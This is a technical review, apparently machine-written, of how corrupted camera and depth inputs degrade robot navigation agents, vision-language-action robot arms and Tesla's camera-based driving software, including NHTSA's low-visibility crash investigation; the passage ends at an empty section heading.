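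A small error rate can quickly fill such a map with false obstacles. If noise creates a false obstacle in a given square in 1% of frames, the chance that the square is blocked after n frames is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 frames. Errors in estimated depth differ from random noise, but this illustration shows how an agent could trap itself behind obstacles that don't exist.

Under depth corruption, ETPNav retained 0.87 of its success on the RxR set of directions but only 0.62 on the R2R set. NavTrust suggests that RxR's detailed directions make up for bad depth, but it also used more severe corruption on R2R, which may account for part of the gap.

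### Does a depth sensor make a robot robust?

A depth sensor clearly helps some agents when only the colour image is bad. RobustNav provides better evidence for this than *NavTrust*, because it tested similar agents with and without depth, while the *NavTrust* agents differ in many other ways. For example, VLFM uses BLIP-2, a vision-language model trained on varied images, and the developers credit both this model and the depth map for VLFM's robustness.

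The depth results show the drawback of that protection, which is that an agent that navigates by depth can fail when its depth sensor does. *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026) reports the same pattern in a different system. Its navigator was highly robust to corrupted colour images but failed under depth noise with a standard deviation of 0.05z², where z is the distance in metres. That is 5 centimetres at one metre, 45 centimetres at three metres and 1.25 metres at five. The paper attributes the failure to the step that turns depth measurements into a view from above.

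The effect of depth errors depends on how the agent uses depth. In *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), a vision-language model picks a point in the image to move to, and depth only determines how far away that point is. Random errors averaging 16% of the distance lowered the success rate from 66.2% to 63.4%. The test was lenient because it moved any target that landed inside a wall or furniture to the nearest free spot. Still, an error in one target affects one movement, while an error in VLFM's map can block the robot for the rest of the attempt.

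*NavTrust* also argues that the way an agent combines its inputs matters. Under depth corruption, WMNav and ETPNav retained the same share of their success, but WMNav retained 0.86 of its SPL and ETPNav 0.79. The paper's explanation is that WMNav processes the colour image first and can then give unreliable depth less weight. This is plausible, but the two agents perform different tasks in different tests, so a gap of 0.07 is weak evidence for one design over the other.

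A second sensor gives the most protection when it fails for different reasons than the first. A time-of-flight sensor provides its own light, so it can work in a dark room where a colour camera can't. A stereo system lacks this advantage because darkness affects both of its cameras. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses stereo depth to counter motion blur and changes in lighting, and reports more reliable navigation with real robots. But noise badly disturbed the stereo estimates in Oei and colleagues' tests, so stereo depth may be least reliable in the dim places where a robot needs a backup.

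Developers can also prepare an agent for a faulty depth sensor. *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (2026) trained a robot's controller with square patches of corrupted depth while keeping its greyscale image clean. This teaches the controller to use the greyscale image when the depth sensor fails, but doesn't prepare it for mud that covers both sensors.

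A model can get good results on clean images without depth. Mistral AI reports 76.6% success on R2R for its own model, Robostral Navigate, which uses one colour camera. ETPNav, which uses depth, achieved 65% on part of R2R. A high score on clean images doesn't show how well Robostral Navigate would perform with noisy low-light images or lost frames.

### Retraining ETPNav

*NavTrust* tests several ways to make ETPNav more robust, using part of R2R. The simplest is to add corrupted images and depth measurements to the training data. Per-frame augmentation picks a new corruption for every frame, while per-episode augmentation keeps the same corruption for a whole attempt. A weighted version of per-episode augmentation uses a corruption more often if the agent has done badly on it.

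In distillation, a teacher network learns from corrupted data. A student network then receives corrupted inputs and learns to reproduce the teacher's actions and internal features. Adapters are small extra layers that learn to correct corrupted features while the rest of the network stays fixed.

| Remedy | Retention, colour | Retention, depth | Lowest success, colour | Lowest success, depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
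| Per-frame augmentation | 0.89 | 0.67 | 51% (defocus) | 31% (multipath) |
| Per-episode augmentation | 0.92 | 0.72 | 52% (black-out) | 25% (missing data) |
| Per-episode, weighted | 0.93 | 0.73 | 58% (spatter) | 32% (missing data) |
| Per-episode, strong | 0.94 | 0.75 | 55% (spatter) | 29% (missing data) |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 | 55% (noisy low light) | 42% (Gaussian noise) |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 | 14% (defocus) | 54% (missing data) |

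Per-episode augmentation did slightly better than per-frame augmentation, by an average of two percentage points of success for colour and three and a half for depth. The developers suggest that a constant corruption lets ETPNav update its map consistently, while one that changes in every frame makes the map unstable. But per-frame augmentation did better (58% against 52%) under black-out, which also varies from frame to frame. Mintun and colleagues likewise found that augmentation worked better when it was more similar to the test corruption.

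The individual depth results are too erratic to support fine distinctions. Switching from per-frame to per-episode training raised success under Gaussian noise from 33% to 59%, but lowered it under missing data from 51% to 25%. Stronger per-episode training lowered success under Gaussian noise to 42%. The table gives no margins of error, and swings this large suggest that chance in training or testing played a part.

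Distillation is the best single remedy overall, because it did well on both colour and depth. Adapters did slightly better on depth, raising retention from 0.62 to 0.89 while training only 4% of the network's parameters. They failed on colour, with an average success rate of 21%. This is probably worse than no remedy, since the original ETPNav lost only 15 points to black-out on RxR. NavTrust attributes the failure to a mismatch between the adapters and the network that processes colour images. A developer could combine depth adapters with distillation for colour, but the table doesn't include this.

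The adapter result also suggests that a depth sensor may not compensate for badly processed colour. The benchmark lists colour and depth corruptions separately, which implies that the colour tests left depth clean. If so, ETPNav had perfect distance measurements in every one of those failed attempts.

The comparison may make the remedies look better than they are, for two reasons. First, dividing by the same clean success rate, 65%, reproduces all twelve retention scores in the table. NavTrust therefore seems to have used the original agent's clean result throughout, instead of each retrained agent's own. Second, retrained ETPNav reached 66% under motion blur, above that clean rate, so some of the gain may come from extra training rather than robustness.

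The larger problem is that the agents trained on the same kinds of corruption that the test uses, which Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule for ImageNet-C forbids. The weighted version departs further from the rule because it chooses its training corruptions based on earlier test results.

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues cleaned up a PointNav agent's images with MPRNet, a network trained on pairs of clean and degraded pictures, and compared it with FEP-Nav, which learns only from clean ones. MPRNet did better under motion blur (96% success against 86%) and defocus blur (92% against 83%). Under simulated rain it reached only 24%, about the same as the unadapted agent, while FEP-Nav reached 89%. The researchers think the simulated rain differed from the rain in MPRNet's training data in ways that people might not notice. *FlowDec* (2026) cleans up images for robots that follow written directions,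 and aims to handle unknown corruptions without retraining the navigator.

### NavTrust's robot test

For its physical test, NavTrust ran Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a RealMan robot in a robotics laboratory and counted the moves and turns the robot needed to reach the goal.

| Condition | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav | ETPNav after augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25 steps | 25 steps | – |
| Low light with noise | Failed | 50 steps | 42 steps |
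| Black-out | Failed | 52 steps | 46 steps |

The results agree with the simulation in one respect, since only the agent with depth reached the goal. Augmentation also reduced ETPNav's detours. In noisy low light, the original agent took 25 more steps than in clean conditions and the retrained one took 17 more, which is about a third fewer extra steps. Under black-out, augmentation removed 6 of the 27 extra steps, or about a fifth.

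The paper doesn't give the number of runs or routes and refers readers to a video for details. Each condition has a single whole-number result, which would fit one run on one route. If so, chance could explain much of the pattern. In simulation without corruption, Uni-NaVid succeeded about 57% of the time on English RxR directions. If it was equally reliable on the robot, it would fail two independent attempts about 18% of the time even without corruption. A difference of six or eight steps between single runs is also weak evidence, since a robot rarely takes exactly the same path twice.

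The paper doesn't explain how the developers applied the corruptions either. They could have dimmed the laboratory, but they probably used a program to replace random frames with black ones. The conditions also have the same names as the simulated corruptions, which suggests that software altered the robot's images. If so, the test shows that the agents can control a real robot when its images are synthetically corrupted, but not that those corruptions match real darkness or a failing camera.

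NavTrust concludes that the gains from augmentation "transfer effectively to real-world conditions", but that claim is too strong for this evidence. A convincing test would need dozens of attempts over several routes, in rooms that were actually dark.

### Dirt, colour films and lights on a drone

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues came closer to such a test with FEP-Nav, because they changed what reached a drone's camera instead of editing its images. In separate conditions, they put dirt on the camera, covered it with colour films, projected disco lights onto it, and projected the lights onto the suitcase that the drone had to fly around.

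After training in simulation, the navigation network learned to control the drone from about 300 recorded paths, roughly three hours of data. People recorded these paths by carrying the drone around one room by hand. The table gives success rates over 30 attempts for each method and condition. "Normalisation only" is the same method as in the simulated tests.

| Condition | No adaptation | Normalisation only | FEP-Nav |
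|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| Colour film on camera | 7% | 40% | 57% |
| Light on camera | 27% | 53% | 57% |
| Dirt on camera | 27% | 30% | 80% |
| Light on obstacle | 47% | 67% | 77% |
| Average of the four corruptions | 27% | 48% | 68% |

With a dirty camera, FEP-Nav succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, compared with 8 and 9, a difference too large to be chance. With light on the camera, it succeeded only once more than normalisation alone, which could be chance. The gap with colour films, 17 successes against 12, could be chance too. Under corruption, FEP-Nav still failed in almost a third of its attempts to get around an obstacle less than a metre away. Results in an unfamiliar building could be worse, because all the attempts involved one kind of obstacle and FEP-Nav's image-reconstruction network was trained partly on the pictures used to train the drone.

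The simulated tests would have given a misleading forecast of these results:

| Method | Simulated spatter | Real dirt | Simulated colour changes | Real colour film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 71% | 27% | 81% | 7% |
| Normalisation only | 93% | 30% | 81% | 40% |
| FEP-Nav | 96% | 80% | 95% | 57% |

In simulation, normalisation alone worked almost as well as FEP-Nav against spatter, but on the drone it barely helped against dirt. Changing the colours was one of the milder simulated corruptions, but a colour film caused the unadapted drone to fail in 28 of 30 attempts. FEP-Nav was the best method under both faults in simulation and on the drone, though it succeeded less often on the drone.

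The comparison isn't exact, because the drone had a different task and much less training, and nobody matched the amount of dirt to the simulated spatter. Part of the gap may arise because the dirt and the films stayed where they were, while *TTA-Nav* describes simulated corruptions that change independently from frame to frame.

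## Robot arms: vision-language-action models with corrupted cameras

A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs robot movements instead of answers to questions, so tests can show how poor camera images affect what a robot does. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested this on robot arms, mostly in simulators. Blur or missing image lines can make an arm fail almost every task, though special training or image restoration can recover much of the lost performance. Changing the camera's position or the arm's starting pose often does more harm than a poor image. The simulated results also poorly predicted which image faults mattered most on a real robot.

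### From camera images to movements

A VLA often receives images from two cameras, one overlooking the table and one on the robot's wrist, along with an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". A vision encoder divides each image into patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, called features. A small network, the projector, converts these features into the form a language model uses for words. The language model combines them with the instruction, and the last part of the system produces the movement. In the main simulator used here, a movement is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.

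Models produce these numbers in different ways. As Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 steps and chooses one step at a time, much as a language model chooses the next word. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, outputs all the numbers at once. Two other models, π0 and its successor π0.5, use flow matching, which starts from random numbers A⁰ and gradually turns them into a movement A¹:

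A^τ = (1 − τ) · A⁰ + τ · A¹

Here τ runs from 0 to 1. In training, the network learns the direction from the random numbers to the movement a human demonstrated, given the images and the instruction. After training, it follows that direction in small steps to produce a movement. Many VLAs predict several movements from one set of images, so one bad frame can affect several of them.

Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where the objects are, the Object suite varies which object the robot has to pick up, and the Goal suite varies what the robot has to do with the objects. Tasks in the Long suite take longer, and most combine two steps. Models are scored by their success rate, usually over 50 attempts per task, or 500 per suite. This gives each suite's score a margin of error of up to about four percentage points.

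### Restoring the image first

Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, tested π0.5 and a smaller model, SmolVLA, with five corruptions: a black square in the centre of the image, Gaussian noise, black horizontal lines covering 20% of the image, the same kind of lines covering 50%, and blurred, half-transparent circles imitating water drops. They then put a restoration network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), between the camera and the VLA. The table gives success rates in per cent. Meta-World is another set of 50 simulated tasks.

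| Test and model | Clean | Black square | Noise | Lines, 20% | Lines, 50% | Water drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Long, π0.5 | 90 | 65 | 87 | 62 | 2 | 68 |
| The same with CRT | 89 | 89 | 79 | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| LIBERO Long, SmolVLA | 43 | 16 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| The same with CRT | 33 | 11 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| Meta-World, SmolVLA | 58 | 33 | 28 | 20 | 21 | 40 |
| The same with CRT | 47 | 41 | 35 | 41 | 32 | 43 |

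The paper's abstract mentions a fall in success rate from 90% to 2% for "VLAs such as" π0.5 and SmolVLA, but those figures apply only to π0.5. SmolVLA succeeded in at most about half of its attempts even with clean images. The heavier lines leave half of the picture sharp, and a person could probably still make out the objects, so π0.5 seems to have failed because the pattern was unfamiliar, not because too little of the scene was visible.

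To train CRT, the researchers ran the VLAs on clean images and kept one successful attempt for each task. They corrupted the frames, which gave 48,660 pairs of clean and corrupted images, and trained a separate network for each of the two test sets. Its training error has three parts:

L = 10 · L_pixel + 1 · L_structure + 0.05 · L_adversarial

The first part measures how far the restored pixels are from the clean ones. The second compares brightness, contrast and structure. The third uses another network, trained to distinguish restored images from real ones, and rewards CRT when that network classifies a restored image as real. This encourages sharp detail, because minimising pixel error alone tends to produce blurry pictures. The third part's small weight keeps CRT's output from differing too much from the original scene.

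For π0.5, CRT worked very well on the lines, drops and black square. But success under noise fell from 87% to 79% with CRT, although the paper lists this result among the recoveries. The LIBERO figures are all whole percentages, which would fit 100 attempts per condition. If that was the number, the drop could be chance. SmolVLA lost 10 or 11 points on clean images with CRT. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues think smaller models are more sensitive to the slight changes that restoration leaves behind. They propose using CRT only when a program detects a corruption, but didn't test this.

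The result for the black square may not hold in new scenes. CRT can't recover what is behind the square, so it fills the gap using the surroundings and what it learned about such scenes, and it had trained on the same tasks used in the test. In an unfamiliar kitchen, it could generate an empty table where there is a glass.

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested only corruptions that CRT had been trained on, so their study doesn't show whether CRT would help with unfamiliar ones. MPRNet, another image-cleaning network, did well on blur but not on simulated rain.

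CRT takes 10 to 50 milliseconds per run, which is fast enough for a robot. A slower method, BYOVLA, uses large external models to find and edit distracting parts of the image. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that BYOVLA raised π0's success rate by 22.3 points when some pixels were dead, but by only 4.0 points on average across all their image corruptions. Each attempt at a task took more than nine minutes with BYOVLA, 50.6 times as long as with their own method, which took about 11 seconds.

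### Blur, noise and fog by severity

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their model of the same name with four others, using 19 corruptions from the ImageNet-C family at severities 3 to 5. In their results, π0.5 appears as OpenPi-0.5, and VLA-Adapter sometimes appears as "VLA-Adapter-Pro". The table gives success rates in per cent at severities 3 and 5, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

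| Model | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Motion blur | Fog | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 25 | 41 → 6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87 → 40 | 71 → 31 | 67 → 19 | 91 → 58 | 93 → 82 |
| π0.5 | 95 → 31 | 52 → 5 | 82 → 18 | 95 → 78 | 97 → 95 |
| VLA-Adapter | 86 → 15 | 46 → 11 | 56 → 13 | 73 → 38 | 92 → 48 |
| StableVLA | 92 → 54 | 74 → 37 | 87 → 37 | 92 → 82 | 95 → 92 |

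At severity 3, every model did worse under either kind of blur than under noise or fog. At severity 5, noise was nearly as harmful as blur for several models, but fog was still much milder. Fog may be milder because it lowers contrast without moving or softening the edges of objects, which the gripper needs to line up with. The order may also be affected by severity levels that aren't matched across corruption types.

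Noise did little harm until it became severe. π0.5 still succeeded in 85% of attempts at severity 4 but in only 31% at severity 5, so a test that stopped at severity 4 would have missed this drop. Spatter, which was very harmful in RobustNav, was the least harmful of these five corruptions for every model except OpenVLA.

The detailed results list π0.5's success on the Goal suite under severity 3 brightening as 8.2%, which is probably a misprint because success was about 97% at the stronger severities 4 and 5. The published average of 87.2% for that suite and severity includes the 8.2% figure. If the correct value is 98.2%, the average should be 92.2%.

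### Why the task suites differ

The same blur can have very different effects in different suites. These are the success rates under defocus blur at severity 3:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.6% | 47.6% | 93.0% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 | 43.2% | 83.0% | 69.2% | 10.6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 77.8% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 19.6% |
| StableVLA | 89.4% | 72.8% | 85.8% | 49.6% |

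Task length probably explains much of the difference between Goal and Long. If a Long task consists of two steps, each about as hard as a Goal task, its success rate should be roughly the Goal rate squared. Over all corruptions at severity 5, this predicts 49% for OpenVLA-OFT (the actual rate was 40%), 41% for π0.5 (actual 48%), 22% for VLA-Adapter (actual 26%) and 52% for StableVLA (actual 45%).

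VLA-Adapter almost always failed in the Object suite, while π0.5 did better there than in any other suite. Length doesn't explain this, and the suite can't simply be harder to see. Part of the difference may come from training. Fu and colleagues trained StableVLA separately for each suite, with different settings, and developers usually train OpenVLA-OFT separately too. A low score in one suite may therefore reflect a weakness of the copy trained for it.

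How a model recognises its task may also matter. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite without the instruction as with it. The model must have identified the target object from the image, so blur could make it select the wrong one. Fu and colleagues suggest that Object tasks depend on recognising objects steadily while Long tasks need fine spatial detail, but they didn't test either explanation.

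### How StableVLA filters image features

When Fu and colleagues compared features from clean and corrupted images, much of the damage appeared in the projector. They added a filter based on the information bottleneck principle. It looks for a representation Z that keeps as little as possible of the raw features X but as much as possible of the information S that the task requires:

minimise I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; S)

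I is the amount of information two things share, and β sets the balance between the two aims.

The filter works on channels. A channel is one feature measured at every patch of the image. For each pair of channels, the filter multiplies their values at each patch and adds up the products. The sum G is large when the two channels rise and fall together. The filter then turns G into a gate A between 0 and 1, which controls how much of one channel passes into another:

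G = QᵀK, A = 1 / (1 + exp(−τG)), Z = V · A

K holds the features themselves, Q and V are transformed versions of them, and the model learns the number τ. The idea is that features of a real object vary together across the image, while random noise does not. StableVLA also keeps the ordinary projector and adds the filtered features with a weight of about 0.29, so that fine detail still reaches the part that controls the arm.

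The filter's formula doesn't support Fu and colleagues' claim that channels of uncorrelated noise get a gate near zero. If G is 0, the formula gives a gate of 0.5, which would only halve the noise. Their derivation includes a threshold that could push the gate lower, but the formula omits it.

The measured gains don't depend on that explanation. Averaged over all suites and the three severities, StableVLA's success rate was 79.1%, compared with 58.5% for VLA-Adapter and 76.2% for the much larger π0.5. The gain over VLA-Adapter is 20.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 35.2%. With the filter alone and no ordinary projector, the success rate was 76.0%. StableVLA trained with only mild cropping and colour changes, so most of these corruptions were new to it. The result is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar faults than the CRT study is.

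The size of the gain is less certain. On LIBERO, Fu and colleagues compared StableVLA with the released version of VLA-Adapter. On CALVIN, a test in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row, they retrained VLA-Adapter under the same configuration. Under corruption, StableVLA completed an average of 2.13 tasks and VLA-Adapter 1.96, a gain of only about 9%. Some of the larger gain on LIBERO may therefore come from differences in training.

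### Poor images compared with a moved camera or arm

LIBERO-Plus changes seven things about LIBERO tasks, one of which is image quality. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA-OFT and for a version without the wrist camera. On the original tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and the version without the wrist camera in 95.3%.

| What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | Without wrist camera |
|---|---|---|
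| Background | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Light | 88.7% | 76.8% |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| "Sensor noise" | 75.8% | 49.9% |
| Arrangement of objects | 74.2% | 69.9% |
| Camera position | 56.4% | 10.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9% | 38.7% |

The "sensor noise" category consists of fog and four kinds of blur, with no random noise. These corruptions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by about 21 points, while moving the camera lowered it by 41 and changing the starting pose by 65. For an arm that several people use and adjust, a bumped camera mount could cause more failures than a smudged lens.

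The comparison depends on how large the changes are. Fei and colleagues moved the camera up to twice as far away and 15° to 75° around the scene, much farther than a knock would normally move it. They also removed tasks that all or most models could solve, so the scores exaggerate how often an ordinary change would cause a failure. The results therefore don't show that a slight camera shift is worse than strong blur.

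Several models coped well when Fei and colleagues added objects to the table but did much worse when they moved the target object. The researchers conclude that the models had partly memorised where objects should be. That would explain why viewpoint matters so much, since a change of viewpoint moves the bowl to a different place in the image, whereas blur leaves it where it was.

A second view clearly helps, but the table's camera-movement row overstates how much. LIBERO-Plus moved only the overhead camera and left the wrist camera in its usual place, much as RobustNav left its depth sensor clean. The 26-point difference under blur and fog is more relevant to image corruption. LIBERO-Plus also replaced the overhead images with black frames, and three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. When both views were black, success fell almost to zero.

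When the arm's starting pose was changed, the version without a wrist camera scored 7 points higher, possibly because a wrist camera moves with the arm and so has an unfamiliar view from the start. Fei and colleagues trained that version themselves, so differences in training could also have affected the comparison.

In 2,000 attempts for each pair of changes, OpenVLA-OFT consistently succeeded less often than it would have if the two changes had acted independently.

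Further training on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes raised the success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, and from 78.6% to 89.3% under blur and fog. With a changed starting pose, the rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%, probably because the new demonstrations didn't vary the starting pose.

### Training on the most harmful faults

Guo and colleagues tried to choose the training corruptions more efficiently. At each training step n, their method, RobustVLA, picks the image or instruction fault ω with the highest score:

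score(ω) = r(ω) + α · √(ln n / n(ω))

Here r(ω) is how much the fault increases the model's training error on the same example, and n(ω) is how many times the method has picked that fault. The second term makes the method return to faults it has rarely tried. With α = 1 and n = 1,000, a fault with r = 0.5 picked 500 times scores 0.62, while one with r = 0.1 picked 20 times scores 0.69. The method therefore picks the less harmful fault, to check whether its estimate of r for that fault is still correct.

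RobustVLA also trains the model to tolerate small worst-case errors in the demonstrated movements. The table compares it with the original π0 and with a version that picks the image and instruction faults at random.

| Image fault | π0 | Random choice | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% |
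| Colour changes | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% |
| Rotated image | 73.3% | 85.9% | 94.4% |
| Shifted image | 74.6% | 72.3% | 92.7% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 88.7% | 95.5% |

RobustVLA nearly eliminated the losses from noise and dead pixels, with little loss of performance on clean images. Choosing the faults by score contributed to this. Removing only that rule lowered average success across all 17 faults in the study from 76.6% to 69.3%. However, the model had trained on these kinds of fault.

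The motion blur result is little evidence of how fast-moving cameras affect these models. Guo and colleagues used a round Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel, which is very mild and has no direction. This blur isn't comparable with the motion blur that lowered π0.5's success rate to 18% in Fu and colleagues' tests.

In this study, π0 was also more vulnerable to errors in the arm's commands than to image faults. Even with clean images, a small constant error in these commands lowered its success rate to 23.0%, and RobustVLA raised it only to 42.3%.

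### Tests on physical robots

Only two of the four studies used real robots, and only one changed what reached the lens.

| Study | Real robot | How the images became worse |
|---|---|---|
| Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues | None | Software, in simulation |
| Fei and colleagues | None | Software, in simulation |
| Guo and colleagues | Fairino FR5 arm | Software, but with real changes in lighting |
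| Fu and colleagues | Astribot S1, with two arms | Software for noise and blur, real oil and plastic on the lens |

Guo and colleagues trained their arm on 25 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate. All methods succeeded every time in normal conditions. Across faults that included poor images, changed lighting, extra objects, faulty movements and misheard instructions, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. More demonstrations narrowed the gap on one task, where RobustVLA reached 95.0% and π0 65.0% with 100 demonstrations. These figures combine all the faults, so they don't show how much RobustVLA helped with poor images alone.

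Fu and colleagues tested four tasks, including pouring water and packing a doll into a box, with ten attempts per task in each condition. They mainly report how much each model's performance dropped from its own result with uncorrupted images. The table converts those drops into success rates, averaged over the four tasks.

| Condition | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.5% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
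| Noise (software) | 20.9% | 7.6% | 33.3% |
| Defocus blur (software) | 56.7% | 23.3% | 46.7% |
| Oil on the lens | 62.5% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Plastic cover on the lens | 52.5% | 20.0% | 47.5% |

StableVLA's success rate fell the least, but π0.5 still completed more tasks in every condition except noise. The paper's claim that StableVLA surpasses π0.5 under both synthetic and physical corruption is therefore true only if the models are compared by how much their success rates fell. Each physical condition had 40 attempts, so the differences between these two models could be due to chance. StableVLA's advantage over VLA-Adapter with the plastic cover is more convincing, at 19 successes to 8.

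The robot results also allow a direct check on the simulator, because Fu and colleagues used the same software library to add noise and blur in both. The table gives retention averaged over the tasks. Blur covers severities 3 to 5 in both settings. Noise covers severities 3 and 4 in simulation and a milder range, 2 to 4, on the robot.

| Model | Noise, simulated | Noise, robot | Blur, simulated | Blur, robot |
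|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93% | 25% | 28% | 69% |
| VLA-Adapter | 76% | 13% | 28% | 41% |
| StableVLA | 89% | 56% | 57% | 78% |

Blur hurt all three models more than noise did in simulation, but noise hurt them more on the real robot. The tasks, training data and cameras also differed between the two settings. Image size alone doesn't explain the reversal, because although a larger camera image could make the same blur milder, shrinking that image for the model would also average out some of the noise. A developer who relied on the simulated results would have protected π0.5 against blur first, although noise caused far more failures on the real robot.

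## Tesla's driving software in glare, dust and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates a car using only cameras to perceive the road. It is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating nine crashes that happened in poor visibility with FSD on. It has not concluded that the cars are defective. Its main concern is whether the software detects that its camera images have become unreliable and warns the driver in time, which corruption benchmarks rarely test.

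### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four Teslas that crashed after entering areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car in the fatal crash as a 2021 Model Y and the other three as Model 3s.

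The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, which looks for signs of a possible safety defect. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The estimated number of vehicles rose from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754, partly because the new stage includes cars from model years 2025 and 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* explains that an engineering analysis involves more technical testing and comparisons with other manufacturers, and that NHTSA typically finishes one within 18 months. The agency then closes the case or pushes for a recall.

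The count of nine crashes matches NHTSA's records. The summary that closed the first stage, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists two crashes under "manufacturer" and seven under "other". It also gives seven report numbers from the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The number of injuries is less clear, because the table lists two injury incidents but only one injury, as well as one death. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, counts two injury crashes besides the fatal one.

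The nine do not include six later incidents. NHTSA's summary opening the second stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes these six only as potentially related.

### How the warning should work

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. For its camera-only cars, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. The system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has made the images unreliable, then alert the driver. It has to detect more than a dirty lens, because fog and dust can hide the road even when the lens is clean.

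The alert has to come early enough for the driver to stop. A car at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) needs about 64 metres to stop under hard braking at 7 metres per second squared (30² / (2 × 7)), and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react adds another 45 metres. If dust hides a stopped car until it is 60 metres away, an alert at that moment is too late even if the driver brakes instantly, so the software would have to warn about the dust before it could detect the car.

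But a system that warns too readily will produce many false alarms. Suppose a car's images are badly degraded in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95 of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others would produce 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Drivers might soon ignore the alerts. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would miss more real problems.

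In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. An alert without a chime might annoy drivers less, but a driver who is looking away could miss it. In a letter dated 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla what led to the change and whether it had tested the effect on safety.

The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle can't clear. According to the letter, wipers can deal with ordinary rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure adjustment with some bright light. The low-light corruptions in many benchmarks therefore don't closely match the conditions in this investigation.

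### What the investigators have found

Tesla's system allegedly fails to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately, and NHTSA's preliminary findings support this. NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

Tesla's replies also revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Electrek applies this finding to the investigated crashes in general, but NHTSA links it to the additional ones, and it is unclear how many of those are among the nine. In the July letter, NHTSA adds that drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they needed to intervene. Investigators are still examining this possible explanation.

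Poor camera images may not have caused all nine crashes. A driver may have had time to brake even without an alert, or the software may have detected the obstacle but planned badly. NHTSA asked Tesla for videos, vehicle data and the timing of alerts, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Tesla's update and its photon-counting claim

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on a fatal crash that happened on 28 November 2023. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the update was connected to the report.

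According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it, though the effect could have been an earlier alert rather than a prevented crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* states more firmly that the update would have affected only three. Tesla's analysis gives little reason to expect that the update would have helped in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns covered both the original and updated systems.

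In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said it had developed a separate improvement called "direct photon-counting", which NHTSA describes as a claimed way to eliminate the degradation from glare. If the term means that the software uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture, it could keep detail that processing would discard, but it could not recover detail where the sensor is already saturated. It would do little about thick fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and for its assessment of whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash.

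### Limits of the crash data

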